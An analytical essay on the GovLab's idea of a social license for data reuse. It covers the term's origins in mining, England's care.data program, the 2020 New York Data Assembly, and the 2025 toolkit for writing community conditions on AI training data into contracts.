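# The GovLab's Data Assembly and the social license for data reuse

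## What is a social license for data reuse, and why might consent not be enough?

A social license is the ongoing acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. The term comes from industry, mainly mining, where companies with all the required permits found that hostile neighbors could still stop their work. Writers on data have adopted the term because an organization can similarly have a legal right to reuse people's data and still provoke an outcry by doing so.

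The GovLab (Governance Lab), a research center at New York University, is among the idea's most persistent advocates. Stefaan Verhulst, who led the writing of its main texts on the subject, also co-founded The Data Tank, a Brussels organization that promotes data reuse. In 2020 the GovLab asked New Yorkers when data reuse would be acceptable, through an exercise called the Data Assembly. It has since applied the idea to data for training AI.

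### What data reuse looks like

Data reuse means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. In *The Need for New Methods to Establish the Social License for Data Reuse*, Verhulst and Saxena note that people usually justify reuse by its possible benefit to society, and that data are "non-rivalrous", meaning that using them once doesn't reduce what is available for the next use.

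A mobile operator, for example, logs which mast handles each call to run its network and bill its customers. In an epidemic, the same logs show roughly how many people travel from one district to another, which helps health officials judge where the infection may spread next. The operator can remove the names and share only daily totals for each pair of districts. If the operator, a health ministry and a university team agree on terms for sharing these totals, they have formed a data collaborative, an arrangement in which organizations from different sectors share data for a public purpose.

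Verhulst thinks the world reuses too little data. Nathler (2023), in *The Trust-Building Power of Social Licenses for Data*, reports that he acknowledges the worry about misuse but regards leaving data unused as an inexcusable loss. He criticizes consent as someone who wants more reuse, on terms that the public will accept.

### The case against relying on consent alone

The operator's customers probably agreed to something, in a contract or privacy policy that few of them read. Such individual consent is still the usual basis for collecting and reusing data about people. In *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, a report by the GovLab and the French development agency AFD, Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2025) argue that this consent is not enough.

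Consent may not be enough partly because people are typically asked for it only once, when their data is collected and nobody knows what the later uses will be. A customer who signed up for a phone in 2018 was not thinking about epidemic maps or AI models. Asking millions of customers again before every new use is impractical, so their original consent tends to become an open-ended permission.

That consent may also not have been well informed or freely given. Verhulst and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy an average person encounters would take weeks each year. Refusing may mean going without healthcare, schooling or an online service. Someone who needs a phone for work will accept whatever terms come with it.

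Better consent could address some of this. European law already requires specific, informed agreement through an affirmative act, while the common American approach presumes consent if a person keeps using a service after receiving a privacy notice. Verhulst and colleagues consider the European rule more rigorous but both approaches deeply flawed. They also find that schemes offering more detailed choices are often hard to use and do not keep up with people's changing preferences. These are serious practical problems, though careful design might reduce them.

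The argument about groups is harder to address with better consent forms, because it would hold even if every customer had read and understood every word. Location data, public health records and environmental measurements have consequences for whole communities. Suppose the phone totals suggest that an infection is spreading from one poor neighborhood, and officials restrict travel there. The restrictions affect everyone who lives in the neighborhood, including people who refused to share their data and people who own no phone. One person's refusal barely changes the totals, and nobody who agrees to share data can consent for the other residents.

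The case for looking beyond consent rests mostly on the claim that consent protects people too little. But Verhulst and colleagues also complain that strict consent rules can obstruct useful work, such as fraud prevention that depends on comparing data across platforms. The two complaints are in tension, and a reader who fears misuse may like the first but distrust the second, because the argument that consent is not enough can turn into an argument that consent is an obstacle.

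The GovLab argues that a social license should add to consent without replacing it. Verhulst and colleagues call consent critical for personal data and deny that a community should override individual rights such as privacy. Consent lets a person refuse even when most of their neighbors agree, and it obliges whoever holds the data to ask. The social license is meant for data that consent covers poorly because they are collective or no longer identify anyone. In the phone example, consent would matter for an identifiable customer's records, while the social license would concern the district totals, where no individual appears and the law may not require anyone's agreement.

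### From mining to data

Verhulst and colleagues trace the term to a 1996 mining disaster in the Philippines and to James Cooney, a Canadian mining executive who spoke afterwards of a "social license to operate". The Marcopper company had been storing mine waste in a worked-out pit on the island of Marinduque. On 24 March, the plug in an old drainage tunnel gave way (Thygesen 2017, *Cross section of Tapian Pit*). The Philippine news organization Vera Files puts the spill at 1.6 million cubic meters. It clogged the Boac River, flooded a village with six feet of muddy water and displaced 400 families.

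Cooney worked for Placer Dome, a Canadian company that owned 39.9% of Marcopper. *An overview of mining-related environmental and human health issues, Marinduque Island, Philippines* (Plumlee, Morton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Placer Dome also controlled the mine's design and management. Cooney used the phrase at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. According to Thomson's summary in *The social license to operate* (2019), he argued that a company needs a legal license from the government, but that local communities can also grant or withhold an unwritten one, and that a project without the community's license risks conflict and delay.

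Cooney brought the expression "social licence to operate" to the World Bank's discussions of mining, from which it spread quickly through the industry. Many accounts wrongly credit him with inventing it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found it in an American doctoral thesis of May 1996, a Shell executive's speech that June and remarks by the head of an Australian bank that August. All three used it as if their audiences already knew it. Vanclay could not establish who said it first, but a British inquiry into the future of companies had used "licence to operate" in much the same sense between 1993 and 1995.

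The disaster could plausibly have influenced his choice of words, given who employed him. But in the passages quoted in *Social Licence to Operate* (Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio, 2023), Cooney describes a more general danger, that local communities were attracting "influential allies abroad" and could damage a company's finances and reputation. *The Social Licence to Operate* (Breakey, 2023) accordingly reads the original idea as practical advice about risk. Communities had gained the power to disrupt a mine, and a sensible company would take account of it. People only later began to treat the license as something a company morally ought to have.

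The meaning of "social license" was loose from the beginning. Vanclay reproduces a 1998 newspaper story about the Canadian forestry firm MacMillan Bloedel, whose new chief executive wanted to improve its "social licence". His managers couldn't find a definition, so they made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law", which is about as good as any that followed.

The GovLab's social license differs substantially from the original concept, despite the shared name. Verhulst and colleagues define a social license in general as ongoing acceptance, but they define one for data as a framework through which communities set enforceable conditions on reuse. They connect this framework with digital self-determination, the principle that people and communities keep agency over data about them, and offer a toolkit for putting the conditions into contracts. This turns a state of opinion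 into a procedure with a written result. Vanclay, who defends the original concept, would object to that change. He regards the license as a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing, and thinks nobody should try to measure it. In his view, a company cannot declare that it has a social license, and a lack of protest does not prove that it does.

People affected by data reuse are also much less able to watch and pressure the organization responsible than people who live near a mine. A mine's neighbors can see when digging starts and whether the river has changed color. They deal with the same company for years, and they can block the road if it breaks a promise. Data reuse happens out of sight, often in organizations that the people concerned have never dealt with. Verhulst and colleagues observe that people may learn of it only after it has harmed them, for instance through a discriminatory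 decision by an algorithm.

It is also unclear who the community is. For the phone totals, it might be the operator's customers, all residents of the districts on the map, or only those whose movements officials then restrict. Verhulst and colleagues recognize this difficulty and note that it is also hard to decide who may legitimately speak for the group. These problems have not been fully solved in mining either. Breakey gives the example of families desperate for jobs and recreational groups who want to protect the local ecology, and asks whose acceptance should count when a community divides. With data, the dispute starts earlier, over who belongs to the community.

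The loss of leverage seems to me the more serious change.

The communities Cooney described could withhold a license because they could make a mine expensive to run, for example by blocking a road. People whose calls are counted in a district total have no such leverage. Their acceptance will matter only if something else gives it force, such as a law, a contract, the press or a profession that stands between them and whoever wants the data.

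### care.data: lawful and unaccepted

England's care.data program shows what can happen when an organization has the legal authority to reuse data but lacks a social license. Almost everyone in England has a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor whose files may record depression, abortions or drinking as well as blood pressure. Researchers had long wanted to use these files.

*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) describes the legal basis for care.data. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up a national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), with the power to obtain identifiable patient records from GPs. Under care.data, HSCIC would collect these records every month for research and other purposes. GPs' contracts with the National Health Service (NHS) obliged them to hand over the records unless a patient opted out, and nobody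 had to ask patients for consent.

NHS England, the body in charge, informed the public by sending a leaflet, *Better Information Means Better Care*, to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. The leaflet looked like junk mail and contained no opt-out form. It explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the HSCIC acknowledged a small risk that someone could re-identify patients with rare diseases.

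Within weeks the objections were so strong that NHS England (2014) postponed collection from April to the autumn. It said patients, GPs, the doctors' professional bodies and the patient watchdog Healthwatch had asked for more time, and it extended its awareness campaign by six months. NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed the following January that the program had still not collected any patient data from GPs.

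NHS England treated the problem largely as a shortage of information. Carter and colleagues thought it went deeper, concluding that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy". They argued that people who take part in medical research seldom study the rules that govern it, and rely instead on signs that the enterprise is legitimate and will not exploit them. The leaflet gave patients little such assurance. Monthly data extraction also went against what patients expected of a doctor who keeps their confidences. The program also aimed to promote economic growth by making England the "default location" for health research, which left people unsure whether they were helping other patients or adding to someone's profits.

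That conclusion fits the events well, but the episode is weaker evidence that consent is not enough, because care.data never sought it. Carter and colleagues doubt that the program could assume the same legitimacy as studies that ask each participant for consent. They point to Scotland, where a health data program based its rules on public engagement and chose case by case among consent, anonymization and official authorization. The GovLab later proposed a similar layered arrangement.

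It is harder to say how many patients objected. Figures from the HSCIC (2016) show that 2.2% of more than 56 million patients had opted out of letting it pass on information that identified them for purposes beyond their own care. HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data* gives the number as over 1.2 million people. The low rate is weak evidence that the rest agreed, since many of them may never have noticed the leaflet. The HSCIC admitted in 2015 that it had failed to act on about 700,000 of these objections because it lacked the "resources or processes", and it began to honor them only in April 2016.

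So individual refusals did not stop care.data. Organized objection had more effect, especially from GPs, whose position in the program most resembled that of people living near a mine. GPs held the records, and patients knew them.

Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016) reports that NHS England closed care.data on 6 July 2016, the day Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health, published her review of data security and consent. The government had requested the review and paused the program's pilots while she worked. She recommended only that the government consider the program's future. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* suggests that the program was closed because her proposals narrowed the opt-outs the health secretary had promised in 2013, and dropping care.data was the easiest way to drop those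 promises. The planned transfer of GP records never took place. When they announced the closure, ministers said they remained committed to sharing patient information, and plans for a successor were already under way.

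## What did the Data Assembly do, find and recommend?

NHS England told patients about care.data only after designing it. The GovLab used the Data Assembly to try to ask people what they would accept while officials and companies were still working out how to use data against COVID-19.

### Two video meetings, an online session and a town hall

The GovLab announced the project on 24 June 2020, with funding from the Henry Luce Foundation, an American charity. Pandemic PACT's *Covid 19, Reuse of Data and the Public*, an entry in a database of research grants, records a $150,000 commitment. In the announcement, NYU Tandon's *Starting with NYC, new initiative weighs pros and cons of data re-use* (2020), the GovLab promised a framework to guide how the city and the state used data in the pandemic. It suggested that mobile phone data could help measure the impact of social isolation, but warned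 that reuse could restrict people's movement and lead to extreme quarantine measures. It also wanted to consider how people "might exercise some control over the flow of data", which a survey of opinion could not give them.

The New York Public Library and the Brooklyn Public Library co-hosted the discussions. The GovLab sorted the participants into three groups:

- data holders and policymakers, meaning the organizations that had useful data and the officials who might want them
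- civil rights and advocacy organizations
- residents of the city's five boroughs

The GovLab called each group a "mini-public". The term usually means a small group, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, that meets to discuss a public question. The GovLab used it more loosely, inviting people to two of the three groups because of their work.

*The Data Assembly*, an entry in the British campaign group Connected by Data's catalog of such exercises, describes two 90-minute video meetings, one for the data holders and policymakers and one for the rights and advocacy groups. It gives the number of participants as 35, apparently for both meetings together. The 55 residents took part separately through Remesh, a commercial platform for questioning many people at once.

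Participants received written briefing materials and three "data re-use exhibits", which described ways data might be reused. The exhibits gave people something specific to react to. If an organizer just asks whether data sharing is acceptable, one person may think of hospital statistics and another of the police reading their messages, so the organizer learns little from comparing their answers.

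Remesh combines features of a survey and a group discussion. A moderator can ask poll questions or open questions that participants answer in writing. The platform then shows participants some of the answers others wrote to an open question and asks which they agree with or prefer. Software uses these votes to estimate how much support each answer has in the whole group. This lets the organizers discover concerns they hadn't thought of and quickly see whether many people share them. Participants react to one another's statements, but they don't have to defend their own or answer objections.

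In October the GovLab presented its findings at an online town hall, where a panel of selected community and company representatives discussed them and how to take them forward. The final report, by Andrew Young, Verhulst, Nadiya Safonova and Andrew Zahuranec, appeared on 16 November. NYU Tandon (2020) fairly described the project as "four months of remote deliberations", but an official or campaigner who joined one of the video meetings may have spent an hour and a half on it.

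### Where the groups agreed and where they split

The GovLab reports that people in all three groups were willing to tolerate more surveillance for public health. They included people from rights and advocacy organizations, which might have been expected to resist.

It is harder to know how far that agreement extended. New York had just been through a terrible spring, and people may later reject what they accept in an emergency. Connected by Data also found no account of how the GovLab recruited the participants in the two video meetings. Organizations that opposed any expansion of surveillance might have declined to take part or not been invited.

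The groups disagreed about location data from sensitive places. Most of the residents were comfortable with organizations collecting and analyzing aggregated location data, even from protests or places of worship. Such data would show how many phones were in a square on a given evening, and perhaps which neighborhoods they came from, without identifying anyone. The other two groups reacted very differently.

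The question was pressing that summer, when people across the country were protesting police brutality. Data holders and policymakers held views closer to the rights groups' than to the public's. They had the most to gain from permissive rules, so self-interest alone doesn't explain their caution. They may have known more about how analysts can identify individuals from totals, or they may have worried about bad publicity.

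The report's explanation is that the sample was diverse by various criteria but "likely did not include a large number of individuals with specific sensitivities", such as political activists or people with particular religious concerns. This is plausible because a random sample of 55 would include, on average, about one member of a group that makes up 2% of the city, and about a third of such samples would include none. Balancing a sample by age, sex and borough does little to change that.

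The explanation also limits what anyone can conclude from the residents' answers. If the people who would bear the risk were mostly absent, the majority was accepting a risk on behalf of others. Individual consent could not solve this problem with groups, and tallying answers from a representative sample doesn't solve it either. A larger sample would include more activists and more worshippers at closely watched mosques, but they would still be a small minority.

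Another possible explanation, which the design didn't test, is that the residents were relaxed because nobody had put the opposing case to them. The rights groups, who could have explained what a police force might do with a map of a protest, were in a different meeting. If an advocate had spoken to the residents before they voted, they might have changed their answers or remained unconvinced. Either result would have been more informative than the GovLab's, because it would have shown whether the groups differed in their values or only in what they knew.

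### Five recommendations

The GovLab drew five recommendations from the discussions. The first is to match urgency with accountability. The GovLab argues that an emergency may justify faster decisions about data, but that participants' willingness to tolerate more surveillance doesn't release organizations from their ordinary duties of care. Organizations should still guarantee public oversight of what they do and give people opportunities to comment and to hold them to account.

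The GovLab also recommends building data literacy. Many government leaders, community groups and members of the public don't know the practices and terms involved in reuse, so they can't participate meaningfully in decisions about it. The GovLab treats informed consent as part of data literacy, since people can't give it without understanding the request. It wants organizations to explain and justify their plans in clear language, and suggests that public libraries could help.

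Participants pointed out that data projects can miss parts of the population or make existing inequalities worse. The GovLab's third recommendation is therefore that organizations check, before they reuse a dataset, whether it leaves out or underrepresents any group and whether their methods could cause harm.

Participants also wanted effective public engagement and leadership from local government and civil society. The GovLab therefore advises organizations to work with legitimate local actors, including trusted intermediaries that can ask the intended beneficiaries for their views. For example, a tenants' association or neighborhood clinic may hear from people who wouldn't answer a university survey.

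Finally, organizations should create dedicated positions for coordinating data reuse, because such projects involve many people inside and outside the organization and circumstances change. The GovLab calls the people in these positions data stewards.

The last recommendation, on data stewards, owes less to the assembly than the others appear to. On the project's website, the GovLab ties its advice on accountability, fair benefits and local actors to what participants said, but justifies data stewards by the complexity of the work. *2020 in Review* (2020) also lists a report called *Wanted: Data Stewards*, a network for data stewards and a course on data stewardship among the GovLab's own projects. The advice can still be good, since a company with nobody in charge of reuse can hardly keep promises about it, but it should not be read as something New Yorkers asked for.

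### The Responsible Data Re-Use Framework

The GovLab turned these lessons into a set of principles for organizations, the Responsible Data Re-Use Framework. It arranged them under six questions: why, what, who, how, when and where. (Its 2025 questionnaire for communities uses the same six.)

One of the principles, purpose-driven reuse, means that an organization should tie any reuse of data to a clearly defined purpose. Another, equitable benefits, means giving priority to reuse that helps everyone, including underserved people and those who are "invisible" in many institutions' records. A third, minimum viable analysis, means reusing data only when this is "the most direct, least invasive means" of getting the desired result.

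The phone data that the GovLab mentioned at the launch make a useful test case. Suppose the city's health department asks a mobile operator for data on how far people are isolating. Under the framework's six questions, the two might agree on something like this:

- **Why?** To learn whether travel between neighborhoods fell after a new restriction, so that officials can decide whether to extend it. "To fight COVID-19" would be too vague.
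- **What?** Daily totals of trips between neighborhoods, with no names and no individual routes.
- **Who?** The operator calculates the totals and only the health department receives them. The police do not. Local organizations help to decide whether the project should go ahead.
- **How?** The operator leaves out any total small enough to point to a few households, and the department publishes an account of what it received and how it used it.
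- **When?** For eight weeks, after which the department deletes the data or asks again.
- **Where?** Across whole neighborhoods, with no separate figures for a particular church, clinic or square.

Most of this is sensible and not very difficult. The principles are harder to apply once the department considers alternatives to the phone data. Subway entries might show the fall in travel nearly as well while revealing less about individuals, in which case minimum viable analysis seems to rule out the phone data. But subway entries miss people who walk or drive, so the phone data are more direct, while the subway data are less invasive. The principle requires both qualities but includes no rule for choosing between them when they conflict, as they often will.

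The totals also raise a problem for equitable benefits because they leave out people without phones, who may be among the oldest and poorest. They also show a lot of movement in neighborhoods where many residents are nurses, cleaners or shop workers and cannot stay at home. Officials could treat that movement as disobedience and send the police, or as exposure to infection and send tests and masks. Because the data supports either response, the department would have to commit in advance to how it will use the results.

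Minimum viable analysis avoids the dispute over protests and places of worship, at least in this case. The department can measure isolation from neighborhood totals, so it doesn't need figures on a particular mosque or march, whatever the residents would allow. That wouldn't work if officials wanted to know whether large gatherings were spreading the virus. They would then need data on the sensitive places, and the city would have to decide whether to follow the relaxed majority or the worried groups, without guidance from the three principles.

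### How much can such a small and brief exercise show?

Fifty-five people are too few to estimate precisely the opinions of a city of more than eight million. If the GovLab had drawn them at random, a percentage near the middle of the scale would have had a margin of error of about 13 points. (At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people.) If 60% of such a sample were comfortable with location data from protests, for example, the figure for the whole city could plausibly lie anywhere between 47% and 73%, so it would be uncertain whether most residents agreed.

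Remesh also supplied the residents using its own selection method, so the sample was not purely random, though Connected by Data calls it representative. A commercial panel can match a city on age, sex and borough and still differ from it in relevant ways. For instance, everyone on the panel is willing to answer questions on an online platform, so it probably leaves out some of the people who worry most about their data. The formula does not account for this kind of error, and recruiting more people from the same panel would not remove it.

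Organizers who use a lottery face some of the same difficulties. DemocracySpot's *Underestimated effects of AI on democracy, and a gloomy scenario* names sample size, sampling error and non-response as the main challenges for randomly selected citizens' assemblies, and adds that their small size makes non-response worse. Supporters of mini-publics can reply that an assembly, unlike an opinion poll, is meant to show what a varied group of people conclude after learning about a subject and debating it. That is a reasonable defense of a small sample, but only if the participants have had time to do both.

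The Data Assembly gave participants little time. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommends choosing participants by lottery and having them meet for at least four full days, unless the organizers can justify less. At six hours a day, that is 24 hours, sixteen times the length of one of the GovLab's 90-minute video meetings. Each group had three exhibits to cover, so it could spend at most half an hour on each. If the 35 participants were split evenly between the two meetings, each person had about five minutes to speak, even with no introductions or presentations.

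The pandemic only partly excuses how short the exercise was. The GovLab could not gather people in a room in the summer of 2020, and advice on emergency data loses value if it arrives after the emergency, but an online exercise can be longer. In July 2021, still during the pandemic, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and its partners brought together 50 members of the public for two online citizens' juries, each lasting a week. Participants in a citizens' jury hear balanced information and expert presentations, deliberate and then reach their own conclusion. According to the institute's *The rule of trust* (2022), the jurors discussed vaccine passports, risk-scoring algorithms and other technologies used against COVID-19. The GovLab involved a similar number of people, 55 residents, so the main difference was what the organizers asked participants to do.

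The Data Assembly also differs from a citizens' jury in who writes the result. Jurors typically agree on recommendations for policymakers. In the Data Assembly, participants reacted to exhibits, and the GovLab then synthesized what it had heard into recommendations and a framework. The synthesis may well be accurate, but the GovLab has views of its own, as the recommendation on data stewards suggests.

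The GovLab's later descriptions of the Data Assembly are too generous. In 2025, Verhulst and colleagues called it "a type of citizens' assembly", which they described as a forum that brings demographically representative groups together to deliberate. No single part of the exercise fits that description well. The officials, companies and campaigners could talk to one another, but nobody had chosen them to represent the population. The GovLab did seek a representative sample of residents, but they mostly typed answers and voted on other people's. Connected by Data classifies the residents' session as an online consultation, which seems about right.

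The label matters because the good reputation of citizens' assemblies comes from a different kind of event. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that would give collective consent to data use. It defines mini-publics by random selection and cites research that they deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are hard for elites to manipulate. Those findings come from groups such as the Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, so they aren't evidence about a 90-minute video call or a session on Remesh.

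The Data Assembly is better described, more modestly, as a quick consultation that found out what several kinds of people worried about. It revealed a disagreement that a survey of residents alone would have missed. The GovLab deserves credit for publishing that disagreement, along with an explanation that makes its own sample less convincing. NYU Tandon said that assemblies in other American cities would follow, to show how interests vary between regions. Repeating the exercise could have shown whether the split over sensitive places was peculiar to these 55 people.

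By April 2021 the GovLab was making a larger claim for data assemblies. The program for its online session *Acquiring a Social License for Data Reuse* presented them as a way for institutions to reflect public views better and "gain a social license for their work". But such a license has to last, and a single round of meetings could at best show what some New Yorkers accepted in the summer of 2020.

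The OECD also expects the public authority that commissions a deliberative process to promise publicly that it will respond to the recommendations or act on them. A research center and a charity started the Data Assembly. At the launch, Adrienne Schmoeker of the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics said that the city looked forward to "learning from the insights", which did not commit it to respond or act.

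## How does the GovLab propose to obtain a social license for data used in AI?

The New Yorkers in the Data Assembly had no way to enforce the conditions they described. In its later proposals, the GovLab tries to give communities one, mainly by writing their conditions into a contract that an organization signs before reusing the data.

### The principle of digital self-determination

The GovLab bases these proposals on digital self-determination, a principle Verhulst set out in 2023 for both individuals and groups. For individuals, he drew on Kant's view that a person should never be treated merely as a means to someone else's ends. For groups, he drew on international law, which gives peoples the right to determine their own political status. On this view, both the village as a whole and each villager should have a say in how data about the village are used.

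Verhulst was responding to three inequalities. First, people who could put data to good use often cannot get them. Second, the people whom the data describe usually do not know what organizations do with them. Third, the organizations make the decisions. For example, organizations track children's movements and messages every day, and neither the children nor their parents have much say in what happens to the records.

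Lack of access is an argument for more reuse, while lack of knowledge and power are arguments for more control over it. Verhulst tried to address all three problems by requiring arrangements that benefit everyone involved, including the organization that holds the data. Digital self-determination is therefore a principle for negotiating, and it offers less than its name suggests to a community that simply wants organizations to leave its data alone.

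The principle also differs from data sovereignty, which *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats as a matter of which institution or jurisdiction controls the data. A health ministry could store every patient's records inside the country without asking patients how it should use them. *Advancing Agency* (Marcucci and Verhulst) extends the principle from data to the design and use of AI systems, because people rarely help build the systems that inform decisions about them.

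A social license is meant to let a group exercise this kind of agency. Unlike a person, who can sign a consent form or refuse to, a village or a language community has no obvious way to give or refuse consent. The IDSD Network, which promotes digital self-determination internationally, presents social licensing as a way to put that principle into practice. The community works out its conditions together, negotiates them with whoever wants the data, and revisits them as circumstances change.

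### From a conversation to a contract

The detailed procedure comes from the April 2025 report by the GovLab and AFD. Verhulst and colleagues wrote it for development agencies, governments and civil society groups in low- and middle-income countries. People there supply a great deal of data for AI through their phones, environmental records and laborious data labeling, but receive little of the benefit. These countries also often have weak data protection laws.

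A community that keeps its data out of AI also risks ending up with systems that work badly for it, because models trained mostly on Western data often give inaccurate or harmful answers in Indigenous and rural settings. This risk is a large part of the case for negotiating over data reuse instead of forbidding it.

The process has three phases: establishing what the community wants, documenting it and enforcing it. In the planning steps that begin the first phase, the organization that wants the data defines its purpose, works out whom the project affects and who can legitimately speak for them, and chooses how much influence to offer. It might only inform people, or it might consult them, hold deliberative discussions or share decisions with them. Verhulst and colleagues say that communities should be able to determine how involved they are, but the organization selects the level during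 planning, before discussions begin.

A trained facilitator then leads a discussion using the Social License Questionnaire. Its 23 prompts are grouped under the same six questions as the GovLab's 2020 framework, but here the community answers them. "Why" covers the purpose and any uses to forbid, such as policing or political profiling. "What" covers the kinds of data and whether to release them only as totals. "Who" covers access, including whether outsiders may build AI models from the data. "How" covers security, complaints and ownership of the results. "When" covers duration, deletion and review, and "where" covers the country that stores the data and the laws that apply.

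In the second phase, the organization and the community turn these answers into a data sharing agreement. The toolkit offers sample clauses for them to adapt with local lawyers.

Verhulst and colleagues describe the social license as the community's continuing permission, and the signed contract as one way to record it. Two years into a five-year contract, a new government may come to power, or residents may learn something alarming about the company. If people then withdraw their permission, the company loses its social license even though the contract is still in force. Without this distinction, the company could use an old signature as proof that people accept what it is doing now.

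The paper still calls for a written agreement wherever one side is much more powerful, because it protects the weaker side and gives both something to refer to. That seems right for data, since a distant AI developer may not notice when people withdraw their goodwill.

### A worked example: interviews in a displaced settlement

The toolkit includes three invented scenarios. In one, an international organization wants to monitor the dangers facing displaced people in a settlement to plan counseling, medical services and childcare. It will interview displaced people and their hosts, and combine the interviews with government statistics. It is also somewhat interested in feeding the data into a chatbot that would answer its analysts' questions.

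The organization invites the settlement's volunteer leaders, whom it already knows, and health workers from local nonprofits. The leaders don't have time for a long process, so it holds one workshop, in person because internet access is limited. A facilitator works through a shortened questionnaire while a note-taker writes down the issues that keep coming up. The answers correspond to sample clauses roughly as follows:

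| Question | What participants want | Sample clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The organization uses the data only to design and deliver health services, never for surveillance | "Purpose" limits use to the agreed aim. "Behavioral Use Restrictions" can rule out surveillance, discriminatory profiling and police targeting |
| Who? | Nobody else gets the data without the community's approval | "Authorized Users" lists the people with access, who must each acknowledge their obligations. "Third-Party Use" excludes everyone else unless the community approves |
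| When? | The organization deletes the data once they stop being relevant to those services | "Retention Period" sets a limit, such as five years, after which the organization deletes or returns all copies |

The retention clause doesn't quite match the request, because a five-year limit would let the organization keep interviews long after they stopped being useful. A careful drafter could easily fix that.

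The scenario itself contains a worse mismatch. When the organization brings back its draft, participants ask for stronger limits on use by the police or the military. The revised clause rules out surveillance and use "by any law enforcement bodies" but leaves out the military. That is a serious omission for people who may have fled an army. It is probably an oversight, since the revision is presented as meeting the request, but the same thing could easily happen in a real negotiation where the organization does the drafting. Participants might catch the omission if they read the revised text, but in the scenario the organization goes straight from the revision to collecting signatures.

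### When an AI developer wants the interviews

The scenario leaves unclear whether the chatbot may use the data. The organization mentions AI when it explains the project, but the final agreement covers only the design of health services.

The sample clauses give a clearer answer. Suppose that a year later an AI company offers to train a model on the interviews, to predict which families will need counseling. Under the clauses, the request would go through several steps:

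1. Training AI goes beyond the agreed purpose, so the organization needs the community's explicit approval. The community can give it in writing, in a recorded conversation or through a certified digital message, and the parties attach it to the agreement.
2. The company is a third party and needs permission to receive the data. It must sign terms at least as protective as the original ones, compensate the community for any misuse and accept the court or arbitrator that the community has chosen.
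3. The agreement normally allows only anonymized or aggregated data. Releasing individual interviews for research requires a separate approval.
4. An AI model counts as a "derivative", which the community must also approve in advance. Anyone who makes money from the model has to share the proceeds.
5. The organization must give the community a plain-language description of the model, a summary of the training data, a list of later uses and the results of any bias audits. If it fails to do so, access to the data stops.

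The clause on derivatives also requires "clear and visible attribution" to the community by name. This makes sense for people who want credit for their language or environmental records. Displaced people worried about surveillance may not want to be named, so someone would have to notice the problem and remove the requirement.

On paper, the community can refuse at several points, but it is less clear who would refuse on its behalf. Community representatives sign the agreement in the scenario, but the standing group the organization sets up afterwards is only consultative.

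Another scenario gives the community more power. A start-up wants stories, recordings and texts in an Indigenous African language to improve its translation tools and chatbots. A committee including elders, teachers and local researchers can veto any derivative work and audit the company every year. The contrast between the two cases is realistic, whether or not it was intended. The start-up needs material the community largely controls, while the displaced people need the services the organization is planning. The same toolkit will produce a much weaker agreement where people need what is offered too much to refuse.

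### Who would enforce the agreement?

Verhulst and colleagues say that the toolkit develops the first two phases but not the third, and that it contains no direct mechanism for monitoring compliance. They have also not worked out full procedures for reviewing, renewing or withdrawing a license.

The sample agreement sets out many rights. The community can inspect the access logs, without notice if it suspects a breach. The parties review the agreement at least once a year, and either can end it with notice of, for example, 60 days. Disputes go first to community mediation. If mediation doesn't resolve a dispute within 30 days, it goes to binding arbitration. It goes to court if one side refuses to arbitrate or a judge has to enforce the result.

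But people in a displaced settlement may struggle to use these rights. They are unlikely to have an expert who can read server logs or the money for arbitration under international rules. A court might first ask whether the settlement is a legal body that can make a contract. Someone also has to organize and pay for the annual review, which the sample clause suggests should include consulting the community, assessing the impact of the data's use and publishing a report.

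The GovLab suggests several ways to provide the missing enforcement. Residents could form an oversight committee, which would be cheap but would depend on volunteers, such as the leaders who had no time for a second workshop. Data stewards could also monitor compliance for the community. The sample agreement makes the organization itself the data steward, although elsewhere the GovLab wants stewards to be independent representatives. Only an independent steward could credibly report a breach by the organization.

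A data trust would offer more protection. It is a legal entity with a duty to manage data in other people's interests, and it could enforce the conditions in court. In a data cooperative, the members own the organization that negotiates for them. Either could employ the lawyers and technicians that a single settlement can't afford, if someone paid for them.

Under certification, an organization that wants data would have to show independent auditors that it had kept to a community's conditions. Fairly Trained, a certification body, similarly checks how generative AI companies obtained their training data. Governments and funders could require the certificate before awarding contracts or grants. This looks like the most practical option, because an organization could lose money for breaking its promises without anyone having to sue. Development agencies such as AFD could begin by requiring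 certification in the projects they fund. Governments could go further and make a social license a legal condition for access to public data.

Verhulst and colleagues also discuss automated tools. A smart contract, a program that acts when preset conditions are met, could cut off a user who broke the rules. An AI system could compare a proposed use with the community's recorded wishes, though they acknowledge that people dispute whether AI summaries are faithful enough for this. Many of the settlement's conditions concern why someone uses the data, which is much harder for software to determine than who opened a file. Software also cannot take back a copy that a user has already downloaded.

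The GovLab designed this process mainly for one community dealing with one data user, so it is harder to use when AI developers combine data from many sources and pass the results along a chain of companies, as they often do.

### What can a clause do after training?

Many of these remedies work by controlling access to data, which a developer may no longer need once a model is trained. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model in response to the training examples. The finished model can run without the interviews, and nobody can simply cut out the part that came from them. Deleting the interview file therefore doesn't change the model, and neither does suspending access to the data, which is the sample agreement's immediate penalty for failing to document a model.

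The sample clauses require the organization to delete or return all derivatives, including AI models, when the agreement ends. Read literally, this means destroying a model trained on the interviews. That might be reasonable for a small model built only for the settlement, but a company is very unlikely to scrap a general-purpose chatbot because its training data included a few hundred interviews.

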